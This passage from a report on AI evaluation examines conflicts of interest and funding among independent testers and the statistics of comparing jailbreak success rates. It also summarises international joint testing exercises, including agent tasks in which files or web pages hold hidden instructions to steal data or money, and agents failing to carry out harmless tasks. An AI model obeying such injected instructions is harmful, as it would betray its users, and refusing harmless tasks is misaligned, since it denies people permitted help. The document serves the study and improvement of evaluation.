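The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman made the most detailed case against these arrangements in two essays. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes the connections around the Forum's twelve member organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, the chief executive of the member organisation Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at CSET and directed an AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charitable funder.

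Bak-Coleman judges these ties by a test in METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman then imagines the same network around oil companies, where most people would probably distrust an inspector funded by a charity whose donors owned the oil wells. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1, and the second essay, published on 3 December, discusses possible gaps in it.

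#### Recent jobs and pending offers

The question in requirement 2.4(5) covers only work for the company during the evaluation, so someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three cases that a similar rule, or one covering job offers, would have caught.

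In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist entry for simultaneous employment was "No". That was accurate, since discussing a job isn't employment. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have told readers about them anyway. The problem is more a badly framed question than a cover-up. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, though, and a stricter rule would have taken the evaluator off the project when the talks began.

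Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no mention of his OpenAI job in the report's AEF-1 checklist. Requirement 2.4(5) did not call for this disclosure, but the general duty in 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts arguably did. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that people who leave AI companies usually can't cash out their shares for some time, so a recent employee may still have a financial interest in the company. There is no evidence that Cunningham had one.

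In the third case, Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor in GPT-4o's system card. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated the same model. The conflict seems mild because the subjects were different, but a reader would want to know about it. Transluce requires its personnel to report potential conflicts. At a minimum, it recuses people who work for a developer or have a significant financial interest in it, but that minimum doesn't cover finished consulting work.

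#### Competitors' stakes

Requirement 2.2 prohibits the company being tested from controlling the evaluator, but allows a rival to do so. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it to comply with AEF-1, but could continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

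If a rival of OpenAI invested in an evaluator, the evaluator might judge OpenAI more harshly, and OpenAI's staff could cite the investment to dismiss an unwelcome finding. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology treat ties to a competing manufacturer as relevant when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

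#### Family ties

AEF-1 covers shares that a spouse, partner or dependant owns directly. As a counterexample, Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, starts an evaluation organisation and tests his old company while she offers him a job there. No specific question on the checklist covers these conflicts, though the general duty to disclose surely does.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That reply addresses whether there was a formal conflict during the investigation, but not whether Christiano and the foundation were already discussing the seat. Asking about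 pending appointments, for close family as well as staff, would settle such cases without anyone having to suspect bad faith.

Friendships are harder to regulate because no disclosure form can list every social contact. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it worked from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosted some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally count as conflicted, and Gyges suspects that METR would fail that standard. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties.

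#### Donors' holdings and future access

Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR names many of its donors, which lets outsiders investigate them, but doesn't show what each one owns. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. The first essay's answer is that the structure matters more than individual intentions, because oversight also has to look legitimate to the public.

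That argument is a strong reason for disclosure but weaker evidence of bias. The network diagrams in the first essay, made largely with AI, show who is connected to whom but not whether anyone changed a finding. METR publicly said it was plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold, which one would not expect from a captured evaluator. But there is no way to count the criticisms that an evaluator decided not to write.

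The second essay also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the pressure testers face when they want future access. METR's account of its own choices supports this. No checklist can remove that pressure while companies decide which testers return, but a multi-year agreement that the company can't end without giving public reasons would reduce it.

### The charge about effective altruism

Curi reported in September 2026 that critics had singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of the movement's donors regard advanced AI as a serious threat to humanity. Some White House officials and AI executives also considered the existing groups too close to the leading companies. Those views matter because the White House prefers the industry to police itself and the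 companies choose their own testers.

The charge is worth taking seriously even for readers who share the movement's concerns. A tester who expects AI to deceive people may count all 30 doubtful transcripts as deception and report a deception rate of 8.4 percent. Shared beliefs can also lead several groups to study loss of control while few study everyday harm.

In response to concerns about its independence, METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. AI companies and safety officials add that their research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former company employees are well suited to judging models. Those replies address ties to companies but not ties to the effective altruism movement. METR's range of supporters is a better answer. According to METR, they include Longview Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, but also the Pew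 Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

People who share the movement's fears have made the opposite complaint. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by someone worried about extinction from superintelligent AI, argues that evaluations have ended up helping the AI corporations. Both complaints could be true, since a tester could overstate a danger in general and still go easy on the company that gave it access. Using evaluators with different assumptions, as the Forum's second condition suggests, would help with both problems. If a sceptic and a pessimist score the same 30 transcripts separately, readers can see how much the result depends on who did the scoring.

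### Who pays, and who might take offence

Apollo Research asks to be paid for its evaluations, and *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains why and sets limits. Apollo wants evaluation to become an established industry in which evaluators earn a fair market rate. It refuses work where the fee depends on the outcome, doesn't take separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and recuses staff who have a financial interest in those companies. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose.

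The ban on separate money is sensible given what happened at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Koivula and Tlaie recount that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. An evaluator that sold a company both safety tests and engineering help would be in a similar position.

METR takes no payment for evaluations, but METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that the organization accepts access and tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models. The Hugging Face investigation showed how much these can be worth. Free use of a model is less corrupting than cash because staff can't use it for personal expenses, but METR would struggle to do the same work without it.

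Transluce is a less clear case. It had done no paid evaluations by 3 November 2026, but its policy allows them if both sides disclose the payment. In 2025, 32 percent of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. METR can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Few organisations disclose their exposure as precisely as Transluce does, but its figures count only donors who were employees when they gave. A donor who had left the company the week before and still held the same shares would not be counted.

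METR is funded mainly by philanthropy, with about $71 million in commitments in 2026. Because it has many donors, it can more easily risk offending any one of them. Smaller groups have fewer funders to choose from. When Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, invited proposals for evaluation work in 2025, it expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million lasting six months to two years. A team on a six-month grant has to think about renewal almost as soon as it starts.

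Companies can also give money without ordering a particular test. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. The company said it did not want to steer the research towards its product requirements. Such gifts let researchers choose their own methods, and they support testing in languages and places that Microsoft's own team doesn't know well. They may still make a lab reluctant to embarrass Microsoft, and under the cardiologists' rule they would count as a tie when the lab tests a competitor's model.

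Governments pay for their own institutes and sometimes for other testers. The UK institute helps fund METR, which also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office, the body that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Public money frees testers from depending on the companies, but it can make them dependent on ministers who want AI investment or have promised voters that the technology is safe.

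Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay the assessors, so a company could no longer pick a friendly one or drop a critical one. Each leading company would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05 percent, or an estimated $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with a protected channel for reporting interference. They take encouragement from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers.

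The fund's weakness is that the companies would have to agree to pay. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start it, and the Forum's members could stop contributing together if the assessments became too uncomfortable. A levy required by law would be safer. In a related proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for one body to both accredit and fund evaluators. This would simplify the system, but an evaluator that fell out with that body could lose its income and its licence to work at the same time.

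| Source of money | Example | Whom the tester may fear offending | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company fee that doesn't depend on the result | Apollo Research | The company, which decides on the next contract | Several clients, and no other business with any of them |
| No payment, but free access and tokens | METR | The company that supplies them | A public record of their value, and a written promise of continued access |
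| Donations from companies' employees | Transluce | Donors whose wealth depends on the company or its rival | A limit on their share of revenue, covering recent leavers |
| Philanthropy | METR; Open Philanthropy's grants | Large donors with AI investments or strong views about AI risk | Many donors with different views, and long grants |
| Unrestricted company gifts | Microsoft's 18 university labs | The company, when it plans its next gifts | Money for several years, paid in advance |
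| Government money | The UK institute | Ministers and officials | A legal duty to publish, and a protected budget |
| Pooled levy | Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund | The fund's managers, or the industry as a whole | A levy required by law, and managers from outside the industry |

A planner should probably prefer several funding sources to one. A tester that gets a fifth of its income from each of five unrelated funders can lose one and keep operating. The report should state each source's share, as Transluce does, because "funded by donations" can describe very different situations.

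### Rules from auditing and medicine

Companies listed in the United Kingdom have to change financial auditors after a set period, which is one way to limit long relationships. Koivula and Tlaie want the same for AI assessors who work with a single company. This would be difficult at present, because few organisations can do the work and METR's findings at Anthropic depended on knowledge of the company's internal systems. Keeping the same organisation but changing its lead evaluator every few years would preserve most of that knowledge and bring in someone without personal ties to the company's staff.

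Medical journals rely mainly on disclosure. According to Bak-Coleman, the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one page long, while AEF-1 is 19 pages. AEF-1 is longer partly because it also covers access and transparency, but a broad question such as "What paid work, offers, shares or close relationships in the past four years might a reader want to know about?" would reveal more conflicts than a series of narrow ones.

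The cardiologists' voting rule may be the most useful example to follow. AI evaluators can't easily do without people who used to work at the companies. Those people could explain how a training system works and suggest where to look, while colleagues without such ties score the transcripts and write the conclusions. In the job-talks case, METR could still have used the evaluator's technical knowledge without letting that person help decide the result.

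### Europe's plan to score evaluators

All these policies depend on evaluators judging themselves. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is working on a system to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Office needs to know which outside evaluations it can rely on when it checks whether providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act.

The Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on 21 October. It expects evaluators to have expertise in both evaluation and the field concerned, and to be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants liked the proposal overall but asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external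 evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

A score suits this problem better than a pass or fail because it could show the difference between a tester that takes one modest fee from a company and one that depends on that company's contracts. But excellent technical skills could also offset a serious conflict of interest in the total, so the Office would do better to publish separate scores for qualifications and independence. The Office chose the participants partly for their experience evaluating these models, so some will probably be scored under the criteria they helped to revise. The Office says the views in the report may change as the field develops.

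## Using a common protocol so that results can be compared

Two independent teams with identical access can attack the same model and correctly report failure rates of 2 percent and 87 percent. The first may have counted single attempts, while the second tried each forbidden request 100 times and counted a failure if any attempt worked. A reader who sees only the percentages will probably suspect that one team did poor work.

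Both figures are attack success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of such rates are weak evidence of which model is safer or which attack is stronger. Most of the group works at Microsoft, and their examples come from published research on jailbreaks.

### How honest teams reach different numbers

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that compared two attacks on one of Meta's Llama 2 models and reported success rates of 89 percent for the first and 31 percent for the second. For the first attack, the researchers collected 392 answers to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising. For the second, they collected one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year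 survival on the old one.

Researchers tried a crude method on a Llama 2 model, repeating each plain request 50 times with the model set to answer very randomly. At least one answer succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best had scored 88 percent on that model with about the same number of tries. The graders were not identical, so the five-point gap means little, but much of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated tries.

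The choice of requests also matters. The earlier comparison used 160 requests that supposedly broke AI companies' rules, and models complied with 31 to 52 percent of them without any attack. Some were ordinary questions, such as how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests on political activity clearly asked for something OpenAI prohibited. A team using this list would often mistake helpful answers for evidence that a model is dangerous.

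Graders can create a difference where none exists. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer half the time, and an automated grader is right about 80 percent of each model's answers. On the first model, the grader catches 76 percent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 percent of the safe ones. On the second, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent. The measured rates are then:

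- First model: 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%
- Second model: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

The second model looks much less safe only because the grader makes different mistakes on it. In a similar real case, researchers found that their graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

### What a shared protocol must fix

| Item | What the teams should agree on | What can go wrong otherwise |
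|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The exact version, who hosts it, its standing instructions, randomness, reasoning effort and token limit, and which safeguards are on | One team tests before a filter changes and the other tests afterwards |
| Threat considered | Who the attacker is, what they want and know, and which requests represent that aim | Harmless questions count as dangerous ones |
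| Number of attempts | Tries per request, and whether testers may learn from earlier tries | The more patient team seems to have tested a weaker model |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, including partial answers and warnings followed by real help | The same answer is a pass for one team and a failure for the other |
| Graders | People or a model, their error rates on each system, and how to settle disagreements | A grader misreads one model's style |
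| Stopping rule | A number of attempts or hours, set in advance | A team stops when the result suits it |
| Reporting format | Counts as well as percentages, every attempt, excluded cases and a margin of uncertainty | Readers can't recalculate the rate under another rule |

The rule for when to stop testing is easy to overlook, but it can bias the reported success rate. Suppose every attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, and each of many teams stops at its first success and reports one divided by its number of attempts. The average reported rate would be about 8 percent, four times the true figure, because a team that succeeds on its third try reports 33 percent. Agreeing on the number of attempts beforehand removes this bias.

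Teams should also keep a record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse, and they found that researchers often left the success rate calculation out of their published code. With complete records, a company can recalculate two teams' results under one rule even if the teams never coordinated.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

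If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |

By the same formula, if an attack works 3 percent of the time, 100 attempts will all fail about 5 percent of the time. A team that sees no successes in 100 attempts therefore can't confidently rule out a success rate just under 3 percent, which is high enough for a determined attacker to exploit.

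The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that no attempt affects another. Real attacks often break both assumptions.

Some requests are much easier to get past a model than others, so researchers can't convert a single-attempt success rate into a 100-attempt rate without results for each request. If 100 requests each have a 2 percent chance of success, ten attempts at each will get about 18 of them through, and 100 attempts about 87. If ten of the requests have a 20 percent chance and the other 90 have none, the average single-attempt rate is still 2 percent, but ten attempts at each will get about nine through, and further attempts can never get more than ten through.

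Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments. Making a model's answers more random barely changed the single-attempt success rate, which stayed around 20 percent except at the highest settings. But it raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none.

Human testers also learn. A tester might have a 2 percent chance of success on each of five attempts, notice which words trigger the refusal, and have a 10 percent chance on each of the next five. The chance of at least one success is then 47 percent, compared with 18 percent if the tester had stayed at 2 percent throughout. If a tester keeps rewording one bad idea, ten attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one. On a live product, the company may suspend the account before the tenth attempt. For human red teaming,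 a protocol should probably fix the hours and the testers' experience as well as the number of attempts.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

A success rate describes only the attacks that somebody tried. When several teams search the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much they all missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers use it to estimate the size of animal populations.

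The numbers here are invented to illustrate the calculation. Team A finds 40 distinct flaws and Team B finds 30, with 12 in common. Team B has therefore found 12 of Team A's 40 flaws, or 30 percent. If Team B is equally good at finding all the other flaws, its 30 findings are also about 30 percent of the total:

Estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

One team found 40 flaws and the other found 30, including 12 that both found, so together they know of 58. The estimated total is 100, which leaves about 42 undiscovered. Because the overlap is so small, the estimate could be well off by chance alone, and the true total could be anywhere from about 65 to 130.

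Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after people inspect a program or design document, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The estimate helps them decide whether to inspect again, the purpose Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) had in mind in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*.

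The calculation assumes that the teams search independently. Suppose the true total is still 100, but both teams learned red teaming from the same guide and try the same tricks first. They find 40 and 30 flaws again, this time with 20 in common, so the estimated total falls to 60. Since the teams know of 50, only 10 flaws seem to remain, when there are 50 more. Flaws that are easy for everyone to find also make the estimate too low. Teams with very different specialities make it too high. A biologist and a hacker may find none of the same flaws, in which case the formula gives no finite answer.

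Two teams are also too few for capture-recapture. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. A company that wants to use the method for red teaming should have at least four teams, though that number comes from inspections of software documents, not tests of AI models.

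A document has a fixed number of mistakes, but endless prompts might defeat a chatbot, so the organisers have to decide when two successful prompts reveal the same flaw. Counting every rewording as a new flaw reduces the overlap between teams' findings and inflates the total. The model must also stay the same, and the teams must not share findings, until the last team finishes. The company is usually best placed to match the findings, because it receives every invited team's report even when confidentiality clauses stop the teams from talking to each other.

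Given these problems, the estimate is more useful as a warning than as a count. If four good teams find almost entirely different flaws, the search is far from finished. Even if their findings overlap heavily, the organisers should bring in a team that works differently before concluding that few flaws remain.

### Guidance from governments and standards bodies

The most relevant American document is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents. CAISI published a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In AI 800-3, NIST used the scores of 22 leading models on three benchmarks to show better ways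 of calculating uncertainty.

CAISI also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network published a preliminary consensus in February 2026 (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). In July it completed its first best-practice document, written for outside evaluators. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* explicitly excludes red teaming, even when automated, as well as tests of agents and of how models tend to behave.

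Much of the network's advice is still useful to a red team. The network separates how testers produce a model's answers from how they score them. It wants scoring to use identical criteria and graders every time. Prompts and settings can vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do, since a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another. Red teams need the same freedom because an attack designed for one company's filter may be useless against another's, and forcing every team to use it would tell them little about the second company's product.

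The network also advises evaluators to develop their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another that they have not looked at. A rough starting point is to use 70 to 80 percent of the questions for development and the rest for the final result. A red team that refines a jailbreak on 50 dangerous requests and then reports its success on those same 50 will probably exaggerate how widely it works.

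Evaluators should also log every input and output, the model version, the hosting company, and whether safeguards were on. The host matters because the same model can have significantly different abilities when run by different providers. The network recommends running each question several times and checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It acknowledges that nobody has settled which of these steps a poorly funded evaluator should do first.

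Formal standards for red teaming are less advanced. NIST's outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), noted that some common uses of "red teaming" conflict with other uses in AI and in other fields. It defined testing as following a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. By that definition, most open-ended red teaming is evaluation but not testing. NIST did not plan to prescribe detailed methods because they are changing too quickly.

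The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on a specification for AI red teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (42119-7). It will cover terminology, how to choose risks and kinds of attack, and how to plan and carry out an assessment. It became an approved work item in April 2025, and the German standards body DIN lists it as a project. Part 8 of the same series, which has reached a working draft, will include red teaming in a wider assessment of text-generating systems. Neither is finished, so a buyer who wants comparable red teaming today has to write the protocol into the contract.

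### What governments learned by testing together

The international network had completed three joint testing exercises by July 2025. They were mainly trials of the testing methods, and they showed how hard it is to get comparable results even from cooperative teams. Some of the prompts were adversarial, but they came from fixed collections, so the exercises were closer to benchmarks than to open-ended red teaming.

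#### The multilingual exercise

The second exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore's institute ran the tests and wrote a guide for people in the other countries, who judged the answers in their own languages.

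Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that on average 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, and attempts to override instructions were the most successful attacks. These figures come from a single run in each language, although repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar results. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups.

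The automated grader disagreed with the human judges on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. Often the model had given a warning and then the harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. Comparing languages with this grader would partly have measured the grader's own weaknesses.

Translation could also change what a prompt tested. The Canadian team, which assessed the Cantonese answers, found that a shared prompt about violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright there had expired in 2016.

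A common protocol also gives power to whoever writes it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls Kenya's part in this exercise "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests. This seems a fair criticism of how the countries divided the work, though not of the findings. In the next exercise, Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and helped analyse the cybersecurity results.

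#### The agent exercise

The third exercise tested agents. In the half led by Singapore, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for help with fraud. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page the agent opened contained hidden instructions to steal data or money.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports pass rates of about 33 to 57 percent for one model and 14 to 35 percent for the other, depending on the language. An agent failed if it committed the fraud, refused a harmless task or was unable to complete one, so a low pass rate could mean that a model was dangerous, overcautious or not very capable. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks.

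The human judges disagreed about what an agent may do, such as whether it may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some judges marked every case as pass or fail, while others were more willing to mark unclear cases as impossible to assess. One automated grader disagreed with the human labels in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. The automated graders were usually more lenient than the human judges. Seah and colleagues recommend settling ambiguous tasks before the test begins and reporting separate rates for each kind of scenario.

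The UK AI Security Institute led the other half, on cybersecurity. The institute, the European AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 40 professional-level hacking challenges and a separate set of 79 tasks, which proved much easier. All three began with the same settings and ten attempts per task, then changed one setting at a time, which let them see the effect of each change.

The choice of tasks affected the results most. Rewording the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools made no significant difference. More randomness lowered the success rate of one model but not the other, perhaps because the second had extra limits on how it chose words. One model ran out of tokens in 81 percent of its failures on the hard challenges, but doubling its token limit barely helped because it was using the tokens unproductively.

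Repeated attempts were important because results often varied on the same task. On the easier set, one model solved 49 percent of the tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 57 percent. A team that tried each task only once could easily have reached a different conclusion on roughly half of them. Increasing the number of attempts from five to ten reduced the uncertainty only slightly, so five may be a reasonable minimum for similar tests.

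These models were fairly weak by current standards, and a newer agent might make much better use of a larger token allowance. But it is still worth starting from identical settings and changing one thing at a time, as the three teams did.

### Fixed tests and open-ended attack

A fixed test can show whether this year's model is safer than last year's, which an open-ended attack cannot easily do. But once the questions are known, developers can train for them, deliberately or not, and the score then improves faster than the model's safety does.

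Keeping the questions secret helps. NIST has started a programme called AITE that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Its first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and it will accept only a few outside tests and models at first, ExecutiveGov reports. Secret questions still become less useful the more they are used, unless the company being tested agrees not to keep them.

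Standardisation also narrows what testers look for. The international network warns that automated scoring can favour what is easy to score over what evaluators want to know. A test for whether a model names a forbidden chemical is much easier to automate than one for whether it slowly persuades a lonely user to stop seeing friends. If every team adopted the same protocol in full, they would all miss the same things, and their agreement would make the model look safer than it is.

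Open-ended red teaming finds failures that nobody thought to put in a test, but teams' results can't be ranked by counting those failures. Three flaws that include a universal jailbreak could be more serious than 40 ways to make the model swear. Prize competitions attract many different attackers but have the same problem.

Most programmes should therefore combine the two. For example, a company could freeze one version of its model and give four teams three weeks with it:

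1. Two of the teams run the same 200 secret requests, ten attempts each, using the agreed scoring rule. Any difference between their results shows how much the measurement itself varies.
2. All four teams then attack the model however they like and submit their findings separately.
3. A different team repeats each successful attack 50 times on the frozen version, using requests that its inventors had not practised on. This gives every new attack a comparable success rate.
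4. People from at least two teams score a shared sample of transcripts without seeing each other's answers, and the report includes how often they disagreed.
5. The organisers match the findings, estimate roughly how many flaws remain, and turn some of the new flaws into secret questions for the next round.

Software can handle most of the 4,000 graded answers that the fixed part requires, so the testers can spend most of their time on open-ended attacks. When the organisers replace old questions, they should run the old and new sets side by side once. Otherwise, nobody will know whether a change in the score came from the model or from the questions.

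GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes how NIST's ARIA programme combines experts' labels with feedback from human testers, and arranges the results so that evaluators can move from an overall score to the details behind it. A red-team report could similarly put the comparable rates at the top and the individual attacks underneath.

Teams can share a protocol without publishing everything in it. According to the UK AI safety institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material such as biological test data and working jailbreaks. Publishing the scoring rule and the number of attempts is rarely dangerous, and readers need these details most to interpret a percentage.

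When teams still disagree after using the same scoring rule, the organisers should not average their conclusions. If three teams fail to break a safeguard and a fourth breaks it every time, the average success rate is 25 percent, but the safeguard doesn't work against anyone who knows the fourth team's method.

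## Recruiting testers and running public exercises

A good protocol requires four independent teams to test the same model, but skilled testers are scarce. Some organisers have opened the work to the public, and others have automated much of the attacking. Both approaches allow far more testing, but somebody with good judgement still has to choose what to look for and decide which results matter.

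### The shortage of evaluators

In August 2026, METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she wanted a team many times larger and that METR could raise the money, but that there weren't enough qualified people. Governments, companies and even religious groups had asked METR for help, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Business Insider article. Barnes's claim is easier to believe because the head of a charity usually has more reason to complain about a lack of money than a lack of applicants.

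In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes Barnes calling METR and similar groups "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. They were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims and run all the tests that companies and governments wanted.

New laws will add to the demand for evaluators. California's governor signed two in September 2026, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators. The other creates a registry of evaluators, which makes them easier to find but doesn't train new ones. A bill in Massachusetts would require yearly compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*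 (Irwin, 2026).

Irwin's sources doubt that enough people have the skills for this. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of those skills at the University of Texas School of Law, said "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one.

Apollo assigned six people to its pilot at OpenAI for four months. If each evaluation under the Massachusetts bill took as much work, a single company would keep six evaluators busy all year. The six companies that signed the White House accord would need 36, which is more than METR's staff in August. This rough estimate may be too high, because repeat evaluations should go faster than a pilot, but it also leaves out evaluators' other work.

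New evaluators often come from AI companies. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who recently left for METR. Contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients, are another source. But Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes software with security holes. People hired from such firms may therefore need retraining.

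Irwin reports that Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill in Congress under which the government would do some of the evaluations until there are enough outside organisations to do them. That seems more realistic than setting a deadline and hoping enough evaluators will exist by then.

### How many people an exercise needs

A few testers can learn a good deal about a narrow product with a restricted group of users. In July 2026, the research organisation NORC described a test of THIA, an AI assistant that gives health information to people caring for older adults and that only research participants will use. Five NORC employees tested it, including public health researchers and non-technical staff. NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026) calls red teamers "independent evaluators", but this was an internal test, since all five worked for NORC.

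A general chatbot needs more testers because the harm can depend on the user and the language. OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o. Adding people helps much less when the test needs rare knowledge. A thousand volunteers who know no virology can't replace one virologist, although they may find ways past the model's refusals that the virologist would miss.

### The NIST public pilot

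The public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024 was largely about how to report flaws. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from late 2024 that focused on finding flaws. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that several of the paper's contributors work for, organised all three with government partners. The paper covers the design of the exercises but gives almost no results.

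The first was part of the pilot of ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. It ran online in September and October 2024. Anyone over 18 who lived in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. Humane Intelligence particularly encouraged applications from AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers, ethicists and policymakers.

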